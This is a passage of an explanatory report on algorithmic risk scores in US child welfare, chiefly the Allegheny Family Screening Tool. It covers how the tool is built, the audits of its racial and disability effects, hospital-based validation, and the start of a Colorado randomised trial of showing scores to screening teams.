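# Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare: Risk Scores, Caseworker Discretion and Effects on Foster Youth and Families

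## How child welfare agencies decide, and where risk scores enter

Child welfare agencies are state or county bodies that respond to reports of child abuse or neglect. They can dismiss a report, offer the family help, or ask a court to remove the child. Since the 2010s, some American agencies have used algorithms in these decisions. The best known are predictive risk models, which use administrative records to estimate the chance of a later event, usually the child's removal from home. Workers see the result as a risk score, often a number from 1 to 20, and in almost every agency they can decide against it. Supporters expect the scores to identify endangered children whom hurried workers overlook. Critics fear that the scores will widen surveillance of poor and Black families and displace the judgement of people who know the case. Who is right depends a good deal on how agencies made decisions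 before they had scores, and on the step at which workers see them.

### From a hotline call to a permanent home

In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls the county hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry all week and says nobody was home last night. The call is a referral, a report alleging that someone has abused or neglected a child. Both the caller and the complaint are typical. Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* reports that professionals made over 70% of the referrals that agencies took up in 2023, and that police and school staff made more than half of the professionals' referrals. Neglect made up 65.4% of the maltreatment that agencies confirmed in 2024, and physical abuse 15.7%, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026).

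A hotline worker known as a call screener writes down a caller's account, works out who lives in the household and looks up the family's history with the agency. The screener, often with a supervisor, screens the referral in, so that the agency responds, or screens it out. Neither has met the family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the screener also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a predictive risk model in use since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services, which operates the tool, described the procedure in a 2024 research summary. Its staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. A score of 18 to 20 sets the default to "screen in" if a child under 16 lives in the household, and a score of 12 or less sets it to "screen out" if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The investigator who takes over the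 case does not see the score.

National figures come from *Child Maltreatment*, the Children's Bureau's annual federal report. The latest edition, published in January 2026, covers the year to 30 September 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals that year and screened in 47.1% of them, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the report by the blog Child Welfare Monitor. In 2017 they screened in 57.6%. The federal data omit Pennsylvania's less serious neglect referrals, which the state handles on a separate track called General Protective Services. That track took 176,496 reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 on the track the state includes in the federal data. The AFST helps screen General Protective Services referrals, so the most closely studied tool in the field is used mainly on families missing from the national statistics.

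If the screener accepts the teacher's referral, agencies in some places then choose between a formal investigation and a milder track called alternative response, in which a worker assesses the family's needs and offers services without deciding whether maltreatment took place. In an investigation, a caseworker visits the home and talks to the boy, his parents and people who know them. The Children's Bureau's *Decision-Making in Child Welfare for Improved Safety Outcomes* separates two findings the caseworker must make. The safety decision is about whether the boy currently faces a serious threat that his family cannot control, and substantiation is about whether there is enough evidence that abuse or neglect happened.

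Most investigations do not confirm the allegation. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in 2024, agencies found 15.8%, or 532,228 children, to be victims. They found the allegation unsubstantiated for 56.2% and sent 13.9% to alternative response. The rest fell into minor categories. These findings are a poor measure of how much maltreatment occurs, because states define neglect differently and require different levels of proof. Maine's victim rate was 15.4 per 1,000 children and New Jersey's was 1.2, but Child Welfare Monitor reasonably doubts that children in Maine are in more than ten times the danger.

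Next the caseworker and a supervisor decide whether to open a case, which means continuing contact with the family and services such as drug treatment or parenting support. They work from the investigator's findings, a list of services the county can supply and, usually, a risk assessment form. Substantiation alone does not determine whether they open a case. In 2024, CWLA reports, 296,738 victims received services after the agency's response, as did 583,698 children whom agencies had not found to be victims.

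If the investigator concludes that a child is unsafe and that no plan could protect them at home, the agency asks a judge to order the child's removal into foster care. In an emergency, the agency or the police can remove the child first, and a court reviews the removal within days. The judge hears from the parents as well as the agency, but much of the evidence is the caseworker's account. According to preliminary figures in the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, 175,008 children entered foster care in the year to September 2025. Agencies can record several circumstances for one child. They recorded neglect in 55% of these entries, a carer's drug use in 29%, physical abuse in 13% and inadequate housing in 10%.

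The agency mostly decides where the boy lives after that, which is called his placement. The decision depends on which relatives come forward, which foster homes have room and how much care he needs. Of the 331,747 children in foster care on 30 September 2025, 39% lived with relatives or family friends, 28% with unrelated foster families, and about 11% in group homes, institutions or other residential care.

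The court makes the last decision. It must hold a hearing at least once a year on the plan for the child's permanency, meaning a lasting exit from care through return home, adoption or guardianship. Of the children who left care in 2025, 46% went back to their parents, 26% went to adoptive families, 10% went to guardians and 9% grew too old for the system. One in five of all the children who left had been in care for more than three years.

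### How many families the system reaches

Child welfare agencies investigated or assessed about 4% of American children in 2024 (40.6 per 1,000). Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023*, estimate that 32.2% of children undergo an investigation before they turn 18, that agencies confirm maltreatment for 9.0%, and that 3.6% enter foster care.

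These numbers come from a synthetic cohort life table, not from following a group of children for 18 years. The method takes one year's records and finds, for each age *a*, the chance *h(a)* that a child with no earlier investigation has a first one. The lifetime risk is then 1 − (1 − *h(0)*) × (1 − *h(1)*) × … × (1 − *h(17)*). A steady chance of only 2.1% a year gives a lifetime risk near 32%. *Cumulative Risks of Foster Care Placement for U.S. Children* identifies the method's weak point, which is that it assumes the rate at each age stays the same over time. Rates have changed recently. *Cumulative Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment and Foster Care Placement for US Children* put the lifetime risk of foster care at 5.3% for 2016, and the current estimate is about a third lower.

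A child's risk of being investigated for maltreatment differs widely by race. Using records from 2003 to 2014, *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, by Kim, Wildeman and colleagues, found that 53.0% of Black children could expect an investigation by age 18, compared with 37.4% of all children and 10.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander children. Those figures are probably too high for today, though Yi and colleagues still find the highest risks among Black and Native American children. The risk is well above the national average in some places, including Los Angeles County, where a Black child's chance of being investigated was over 70%, according to Youth Today's *Black children most likely to be investigated by CPS, study says* (2021).

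Native American children also have the highest rate of foster care, followed by Black children. In September 2025, 13.4 of every 1,000 Native American children were in care, compared with 7.4 of every 1,000 Black children, 3.5 white children and 3.1 Hispanic children. These rates don't show how much of a gap comes from differences in need and how much from differences in treatment. Poverty could contribute, as could who gets reported or how workers respond to the same facts.

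### Two kinds of error

At each of these steps, an agency can make two kinds of error. It can fail to act when a child is in danger (a false negative, or miss), or it can act against a family whose child was safe (a false positive, or false alarm). Because its information is uncertain, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless it gets better at identifying which children are in danger.

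How many false alarms a screener should accept depends on how bad each kind of error seems. Let *p* be the chance that a child is in danger, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a needless investigation. Investigating has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). A screener who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore investigate at any risk above 10%. Just above that threshold, about nine in ten investigations will be of safe families, but the screener's weighting of the two errors still justifies them.

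Agencies tend to feel misses, where they fail to protect a child, more than false alarms because they find out about them. When a child dies after an earlier referral, the referral is on file, and reporters and lawmakers can trace the decision to a named worker. A needless investigation ends as a closed file, and a needless removal is even harder to recognise because nobody sees what would have happened had the child stayed at home. The Children's Bureau acknowledges in its decision-making brief that some false alarms never come to light, and that misses often drive policy because of their consequences for the child, the agency and its staff. Yet the worst misses, in which a child dies, are very rare. Between 2010 and 2023, states attributed roughly 2.0 to 2.8 deaths per 100,000 children a year to maltreatment, according to *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US*, while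 agencies now investigate or assess about 4,000 per 100,000.

Fear of missing a child in danger is only one influence on agencies' decisions. Despite that fear, agencies cut the share of referrals they screen in by ten percentage points in seven years, and entries to foster care fell from 216,450 in 2020 to about 175,000. Child Welfare Monitor, a critic of the trend, attributes much of the decline to a growing belief among officials that intervention does families more harm than good. Texas has narrowed its legal definition of neglect, and New York now requires stronger evidence to substantiate an allegation. After a publicised death, workers can therefore face pressure to intervene more while state policy favours intervening less.

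### Four ways of deciding

For most of the field's history, caseworkers judged risk unaided. An experienced worker can notice things that no form covers. But workers in the same office often reach different decisions on similar facts. According to the Children's Bureau, this is partly because they look for information that confirms a first impression and lean too heavily on recent cases or on whatever they learned last.

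Agencies first tried to reduce their reliance on individual workers' judgment by using consensus. Experts agreed on a list of factors that research and practice tied to maltreatment, and workers assessed each family against the list. In some agencies, teams also discuss each referral and decide together, as screening teams in Colorado do. This gives a single worker's hunch some scrutiny, but it doesn't settle how much each factor should count, and a group can still agree on a wrong decision.

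Actuarial checklists use data from past cases to decide how much weight each fact gets. Researchers find which facts were associated with later maltreatment and give each a number of points. The most widely used system is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of checklists used in some version by about two thirds of states. Its risk assessment adds up the points for a worker's answers. Suppose, with weights invented for illustration, that the hungry boy's family gets one point because the referral alleges neglect, one for an earlier investigation, one because three children live in the home, and two because the mother has a current drinking problem. The total is 5. If 0 to 1 counts as low risk, 2 to 4 as moderate, 5 to 8 as high and 9 or more as very high, the family is high risk, and agency policy might recommend opening a case. But the answer about drinking depends on the worker's judgement.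 If another worker met the same mother and decided that her drinking was not a problem, the total would drop to 3 and the family would be rated moderate risk.

Predictive risk models, the newest method, replace the questionnaire with a score that a computer calculates from existing government records, using far more items than a worker could fill in. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Californian comparison of the 7% of children whom a predictive model ranked as highest risk with an equally large group whom SDM had marked as very high risk. Of the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, against 50.3% of the SDM group. The shares with a later substantiated allegation were 33.0% and 12.8%. Allegheny has an interest in the result, and the foster care comparison may favor the model because such models are built to predict outcomes of that kind, while SDM's risk assessment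 is designed to predict repeated maltreatment. That difference in purpose less easily explains the gap in substantiated allegations. Both comparisons measure how well the tools rank families, and a better ranking improves safety only if workers act on it and their actions help.

### Discretion

Discretion is a caseworker's authority to decide by judgement within the law and the agency's rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of discretion among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public on the state's behalf. These workers have too many cases and too little time, their goals are vague or conflicting, most of their clients cannot go elsewhere, and no rulebook covers every situation. They therefore develop routines and shortcuts to get through the work. Lipsky argued that these routines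 together become the policy clients experience, even when they differ from the statute.

Lipsky's account gives reasons both to protect caseworkers' discretion and to limit it. With discretion, a caseworker can recognise that a family's fridge is empty because a pay cheque is late. But two caseworkers can also treat the same empty fridge differently, or treat a Black family's differently from a white family's. Managers have long tried to limit discretion with forms and rules, and now also do so with risk scores.

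Risk scores can affect a worker's assessment of a family and the threshold at which that worker acts. The Children's Bureau brief distinguishes the two, and people who agree on the danger can still disagree about removal. A score presented alone can affect the assessment. A default such as Allegheny's can also affect the threshold, because a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor to override it.

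Most research has focused on hotline screening, but agencies have also used risk scores in other decisions, some made before any referral and some long after a child's removal from home.

| Decision point | What the score helps decide | A place that has used one |
|---|---|---|
| Before any referral | Which parents of newborns to offer intensive voluntary support | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (Hello Baby) |
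| Screening | Whether to investigate a referral | Allegheny County (AFST) |
| Investigation | Which open investigations need closer supervision | Los Angeles County (Risk Stratified Supervision) |
| Case opening | Whether to keep working with a family after the investigation | California (SDM family risk assessment) |
| Placement | What level of care a foster child needs, and what the foster parents are paid | Wisconsin (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) |
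| Adoption | Which prospective parents to consider for a waiting child | Florida (Family-Match) |

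## How a risk score is built, and what audits of the models found

The AFST is the best documented of these tools. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has published the methods and variables for two versions of it, and in 2021 gave outside auditors the weights. Much of what outsiders know about how such scores work, and where they go wrong, therefore comes from this one county.

### From county records to a number

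When a screener runs the tool, software searches the county's data warehouse for everyone on the referral, including the child, siblings, parents, other adults in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The first version drew on records from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health services (treatment for mental illness and addiction). Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that the county wanted a tool because screeners could already open these records but had little time, and a father's recent jail stay might weigh heavily in one decision and go unnoticed in the next. When the developers scored past referrals, they found workers had screened out 25% of those in the highest risk group and screened in 24% of those in the lowest.

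Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes how the second version was built. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014. Each record covered one child on one referral, so a family with three children and two referrals produced six records. The team attached 451 variables describing the family's history up to the referral, then checked whether the child entered foster care in the following two years. They trained the model only on the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the referral in. The model therefore estimates how likely a court is to remove the child within two years if the county investigates. The department describes this outcome as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the removal.

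The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each variable *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results to a starting value *b₀*, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p*:

*z* = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + … + *bₖxₖ*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For the hungry seven-year-old, using weights invented for illustration, the starting value is −3, each referral in the past year adds 0.4, and a parent's time in the county jail in the past year adds 0.6. If the boy has two earlier referrals and his father has been in jail, *z* is −1.6 and the probability is 17%. Without the jail record, *z* is −2.2 and the probability is 10%.

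With 451 variables, an ordinary logistic regression will fit accidents of the old data along with real patterns. The developers used a variant called LASSO, which picks the weights that minimise

−(1/*n*) Σ [*yᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*)] + λ(|*b₁*| + |*b₂*| + … + |*bₖ*|)

Here *n* is the number of records, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the child in record *i* entered foster care and 0 if not. The first part is small when the model gives high probabilities to children who entered care and low ones to children who did not. The second part adds a penalty that grows with the absolute size of each weight, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A variable that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the model. To set λ, the developers divided the training data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until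 each part had been used for testing. LASSO kept 126 of the 451 variables. Their selection is weak evidence of what causes maltreatment, because when two variables carry much the same information, LASSO can keep one and discard the other.

Hotline staff do not see *p* itself. The developers ranked the old records by probability and cut them into 20 equal bands, so a child who scores 20 has a probability that would have fallen in the top 5% of those records. The software scores every child on the referral, but the screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score triggers the default to screen in, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of the number (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). A supervisor who wants to screen out such a referral must give written reasons.

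When the second version took effect, 24% of referrals met the high-risk rule. Only 4% met the low-risk rule, which then required a score below 11 and no child under 12. The county has since relaxed both limits. For the remaining 72%, the screener saw a number on a bar running from green to red, with no recommendation.

### What changed between versions

The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two models. One predicted removal, and the other predicted whether a child whose referral the county screened out would be referred again within two years. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

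The developers dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. Repeated calls often arise from custody disputes, so a high score did not necessarily mean a child was in danger. Referral is also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, and a model that predicts referrals will reproduce that imbalance. Screeners told the county that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to warrant investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

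The second version also uses the current allegation, which the first ignored, and the child's birth record. The developers dropped public benefits records and most of the behavioural health variables because agencies had changed how they recorded the data, but they were already working on restoring the behavioural health variables. The model still includes other indicators of poverty among its 126 variables, including the neighbourhood's poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

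### How well the model ranks children

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two children who entered care scored 20 and 12, and three who stayed at home scored 15, 8 and 3. Pairing each child who entered care with each who stayed at home gives six pairs. The child with 20 outranks all three who stayed at home and the child with 12 outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

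Real models do somewhat worse than that. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report an AUC of 0.76 for a LASSO model used in a large Colorado county. The same developers trained it on about 500,000 records from across the state. Grimon and Mills compare this with 0.72 for Allegheny, from an internal 2019 county report. Allegheny's published figure for its second version is 0.76, and outside auditors who refitted a slightly later version got 0.74. Different versions and test data could explain the spread. A model with any of these AUCs ranks a pair of children correctly about three times in four.

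A flawed test can easily inflate a model's AUC. In early 2017 the developers reported an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, and recommended adding it to the tool. They later realised that they had put some siblings in the training set and others in the test set, which can raise a model's score because it is tested on families it was trained on. When they kept all the children on a referral in the same set, the random forest scored 0.76, no better than LASSO. The data had also changed in the meantime, but the split siblings probably account for a good part of the drop. The county then chose LASSO, partly because staff can check and repair a list of weights more easily than hundreds of trees.

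An AUC measures only how well the scores rank children by risk, but it matters more to a screener how likely removal is at a given score. In Colorado, the chance of removal within two years was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Even a child with the highest possible score was therefore slightly more likely than not to stay at home, which a screener who sees only "20 out of 20" might not realize. The software displayed the probability in a corner of the screen, but Grimon and Mills found that workers seem to have discussed only the score.

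Based on the test results in the second version's methodology, Allegheny's high-risk rule flags 238 of every 1,000 referrals that the county investigated. In about 113 of those, at least one child enters foster care within two years, and in the other 125 none does. The rule also misses about 98 referrals that end in a removal. These errors are large, but a simpler rule did worse than the model when the developers tested the first version. The simpler rule flagged every referral that named someone with at least two referrals in the past year. It flagged 21% of referrals, and 15% of those led to foster care. When the model flagged the same number, 27% did.

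### Why large families score higher

The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so each additional child makes a flag more likely. The scale is built so that about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* children scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15% for an only child, 28% for two children and 48% for four. The true increase is smaller because siblings share parents and records, and their scores are usually close. Family size also affects the scores themselves, because each child's score draws on the histories of other people on the referral, and a larger household is more likely to include somebody with a jail or probation record.

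*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the AFST by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller was worried about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score places the whole family under the high-risk rule.

The county scores every child in the home because staff must assess all of them when they visit, whichever child the caller named. The developers also learned from front-line staff that the label "victim" in the county's data is somewhat arbitrary. These are good reasons to score all the children but weaker reasons to show only the highest score, since the screen could list three scores as easily as one. The Colorado version listed every score and displayed the highest most prominently.

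### Removal is not the same as harm

The model estimates whether a court will remove a child, which is an indirect measure of the danger screeners want to assess. The developers would have preferred a more direct outcome but could not find a usable one. Substantiation is not very meaningfully defined for the neglect referrals the tool scores. Deaths and near-deaths are clear enough, but rare. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children in the county died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral, including ten whom screeners had screened out. Removals are more common, the county records them reliably, and a judge has to approve them.

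Removals still begin with a caseworker's judgement. If workers in the past removed poor or Black children more readily than other children in equal danger, then a model that predicts removals will give those children higher scores and correctly predict what the agency would do. A good AUC doesn't rule out this bias, because it is also measured against removals. The same problem affects the decision rule from the previous section, which weighs the chance of danger against the consequences of the two errors. A 48% chance of removal could mean a chance of danger above or below 48%, depending on how readily the agency removes children.

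The ACLU also warns of circularity. The score influences whom the county investigates, investigation makes removal more likely, and new removals can become training data for the next model. Investigators do not see the score, so a high score cannot directly influence their decision to remove a child, but it can lead to an investigation.

Another difficulty is that the model scores every family referred to the county, including those a screener would turn away. In training the second version, the developers excluded 36,410 records of children whose referrals had been screened out, because nobody can know what an investigation would have led to. If two families have identical records, but one caller describes a frightened child and the other complains about noise, a screener may investigate only the first. The model then learns from the first family's outcome and applies it to the second. Adding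 the type of allegation in the second version should have reduced this error, but a category such as "neglect" captures little of what a caller says. The county's data suggest that screeners knew something useful, since 13% of the children they screened in entered foster care within two years, against 5% of those they screened out. The investigation itself probably caused some of that gap, but the figures don't show how much.

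The developers acknowledge this problem. They write that they would ideally train the model on children for whom the agency had done nothing, but no such data exist. Intervention distorts the outcome data for investigated families too. If a child stayed at home because the mother got drug treatment in time, the child appears in the data as one who was never at high risk.

A parent who uses a county clinic or Medicaid adds records to the county's data warehouse, while a parent who uses a private therapist or private insurance does not. The model can therefore have different data on two families with the same troubles because one of them is poorer. Poverty may well be associated with real danger to children, in which case some of these records carry useful information. But the model cannot distinguish a record that reflects danger from one that reflects only a lack of money, particularly when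 the outcome it predicts may also depend on money.

### The ACLU audit

The ACLU and HRDAG had unusually good access. The county gave them de-identified training data with around 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of scores from early 2021. The auditors mostly examined the version in use in July 2021, a slight update of the second version. They compared different ways of presenting the scores and refitted the model using the developers' procedure with groups of variables removed.

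The auditors' main finding on race concerns the use of each household's highest score. When they scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell into each band except the lowest and the highest. The county's rules, which combine the highest score with the children's ages, classified 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

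Some of the inputs differ widely between Black households and others. Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27% of Black households and 9% of others, and someone had a county jail record in 65% and 40%. Many of these variables record whether a person has *ever* been in the system. A parent who once spent time in the county jail is flagged permanently, even if no conviction followed, and can do nothing to lower the score.

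The auditors then tested how much such data improved the model. Removing the juvenile probation variables lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and removing the "ever" variables also lowered it to 0.737. The county had said it wanted to base decisions on as much information as possible, but these variables hardly improved the ranking while raising the scores of particular families.

To examine how the model treated disability, the auditors looked at three variables recording whether the child or the alleged perpetrator had ever used county behavioural health services and how recently a parent had. Among people in the data who were identical on every other variable in the model, those with a behavioural health record for the alleged perpetrator scored up to three points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where the default is to investigate.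 Removing the behavioural health data lowered the model's AUC by less than 0.01. The version in use when the audit came out also included diagnoses of particular disorders, some of which count as disabilities under American law.

The gap between 33% and 20% could partly reflect a difference in need, so it does not by itself show that the model treats Black families unfairly. The developers had tested for bias by comparing how often children under the high-risk rule and children outside it entered foster care. Those under the rule were 3.1 times as likely to enter among Black children and 3.2 times as likely among non-Black children. The developers also found that non-Black children's scores were, if anything, slightly too high for their actual rate of removal. But these comparisons treat past removals as the correct outcomes, which the critics dispute. The ACLU declined to say whether the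 tool was "fair" by any statistical measure.

Deleting the disputed variables would not close the gap either. Among referrals listing five or more people, the high-risk rule recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the "ever" variables, the difference shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so most of it must come from the remaining variables or the way the tool combines them. The audit's strongest result is a narrower one, that several models rank children about equally well. Choosing among them therefore means deciding which families should face extra suspicion, and the county cannot justify that decision by citing the AUC.

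HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* mistakenly lists race among the tool's inputs. According to the county's documentation, the developers tested race in the first version and left it out. Including it would have raised the AUC from 0.760 to 0.765 and the Black share of the highest-risk group from 51% to 56%. The developers acknowledged that criminal justice records and other variables would still carry some of the same information.

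The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published its audit. In its earlier *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had agreed with its ethics reviewers that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk available would itself be ethically troubling. That is a serious argument against going back to unaided judgement, but a much weaker one against the ACLU's point that a model without the disputed data would be practically as accurate.

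Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, later compared it with the decisions workers made before it existed. Those workers screened in referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than referrals involving White children, and the gap narrowed after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in 2024 that racial differences had also generally narrowed, though not disappeared, under the LASSO version. These findings don't contradict the audit, because a tool can improve on screeners' earlier decisions and still be worse than another version the county could have built from the same data.

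### When the data come from a worker's ratings

The AFST uses administrative records, while older checklists use caseworkers' ratings, which some newer algorithms reuse as data. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) tested how well such ratings match what the same workers wrote in their notes. They studied the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a checklist on which investigators rate each risk factor from 0 (none) to 5 (high). More than 30 states have adopted some form of it. An earlier research project in Washington State had gathered 2,000 cases and converted the caseworkers' notes into numbers, so the notes could be compared with the ratings.

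The notes and the checklist often did not match. Among cases in which the notes described an unsafe home, the checklist recorded no risk in 31.5%. The figure was 27.2% for economic hardship, 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse and 9.5% for medical evidence of physical injury. Mismatches in the other direction were mostly rarer, but where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves, the checklist showed moderate or higher risk in 45% of cases.

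The researchers point out that these percentages are not error rates for the checklist, since one person wrote both accounts and either could be wrong. Some mismatches are reasonable. For example, a worker might rate sexual abuse as high on the form because it happened, but write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has thrown the abuser out. A model trained on the form alone would get the high rating without that explanation.

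Saxena and colleagues also found that, of the individual ratings, the parent's cooperation with the agency was most strongly associated with a high overall risk rating. Each extra point of concern about cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by about 1.5. Cooperation was closely correlated with the worker's ratings of parenting skill and of how well the parent protected the child, so a general impression of the parent may influence all the ratings. A mother who distrusts the agency, or who has been assigned a brusque caseworker, could therefore be rated as more dangerous. The AFST has no variable for cooperation, but it does count earlier findings of maltreatment, case openings and removals, all of which may have been influenced by workers' impressions of parents.

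Two other widely used questionnaires did badly in a smaller test. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used records from a Midwestern agency that works to reunite families to predict which children would go home. Their best model using questionnaire scores was right 86.4% of the time but identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. Guessing "not reunited" at random for one family in five would have identified 20%. Most families in the data did reunite, so a model could be right most of the time by nearly always predicting reunion. A model using the topics of caseworkers' notes identified 35.7% of the children who did not go home. The samples were small, with only 145 records behind the 16.7% figure, and the results cannot safely be applied to the AFST, which has far more data and predicts a different event.

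### Do the scores track injuries?

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from hospitals. The AFST's developers linked the county's referrals to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If the AFST predicted only the habits of the child welfare agency, there would be little reason to expect its scores to correlate with injuries that doctors recorded independently.

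The first version used the highest removal score each child had ever received. Of children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had been to the hospital after a physical assault, against 0.18% of children whose highest score was 1, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was about 21 for self-inflicted injuries among those aged 7 to 17, but only 1.4 for accidental falls, which have less to do with how a family treats a child. This is the pattern one would hope to see, but the comparison also counted injuries from before the referral, and an assault can itself be the reason for a referral.

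The second version's developers therefore repeated the analysis using only hospital visits that came after the scored referral. The associations were weaker but remained. After a referral that met the high-risk rule, the odds of a later visit were 1.73 times as high as after other referrals for any injury, 1.46 times as high for injuries suggesting abuse, and 1.71 times as high for suicide or self-harm. The developers also tested cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, because an association with cancer could mean that the scores were only identifying children who use the hospital more. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no association.

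Broken down by race, the results are less comfortable.

| Later hospital visit | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury suggesting abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (should be near 1) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores tracked injuries less closely for Black children. This would be expected if more of their scores reflected contact with public agencies and less reflected danger, though other explanations are possible. The cancer check failed for non-Black children because their ratio for cancer was slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury, and chance alone does not easily explain this. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the county's conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only" is stronger than these numbers support.

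Like injuries, deaths and near-deaths were more common among children with higher scores. There were about 0.07 more per 1,000 children for each extra point, counting only events more than 50 days after the referral. Under the first version, the highest risk group contained 24% of all referrals and 49% of those involving a child who at some time died or nearly died from maltreatment.

Moon and colleagues object that hospital comparisons of this kind may be confounded, because agencies intervene in families they consider high risk. This could bias the results in either direction. If intervention protects children, it will prevent some injuries among high scorers, and the link between score and danger will look weaker than it is. If caseworkers send children to be examined, the extra hospital visits among high scorers will make the link look stronger than it is.

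The Colorado data avoid part of this problem. Grimon and Mills studied children in the control group of their trial. Workers never saw these children's scores, so the scores could not have influenced what the agency did. They also excluded hospital visits in the first 30 days, when an investigation might itself lead to a doctor's visit. Children with higher scores still later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across racial groups, sexes and income levels. However, only about 4% of the children were Black, so the Colorado data provide little evidence about the racial difference in Allegheny.

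## Randomised trials: what changes when workers see a score

A score that ranks children well can still fail to improve their lives if workers ignore it or use it badly. In three American counties, researchers have tested the effect of scores by showing them to workers for a random selection of families, hiding them for the rest, and comparing what happened to the children. Workers kept their discretion in all three trials, so the results show the effect of giving workers a score, which may be quite different from the effect of replacing workers with one.

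### The Colorado trial

The most fully reported trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where Grimon and Mills tested the tool described in the previous section. Three or four teams of about five workers meet there each weekday morning to review new referrals. One worker reads out the caller's account, others look up the family's history, and another types notes. The whole team must agree on whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30% of referrals, well below the national rate.

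From 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022, a team member also looked up each referral in the tool, which showed the children's scores for about half the families and no scores for the rest. Workers knew the assignment was random. A family kept its assignment if someone referred it again, which mattered because the average child appeared on about two referrals during the trial. Families known to the agency often split up and recombine, so the software randomly assigned mothers and gave children their biological mother's assignment. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

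The teams could already look up almost everything that went into the score, which summarised past records. The score left out the current allegation, which only the team knew about, and managers trained workers to keep this in mind. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history probably gets a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Nobody checked whether workers used the tool, but they wrote down the score for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could have seen.

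### Fewer injuries, but a smaller effect than first reported

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit into a "harm index": urgent visits, injuries, emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or other substances, deliberate injuries, and visits for which the hospital recorded maltreatment. They again left out the first 30 days after the referral.

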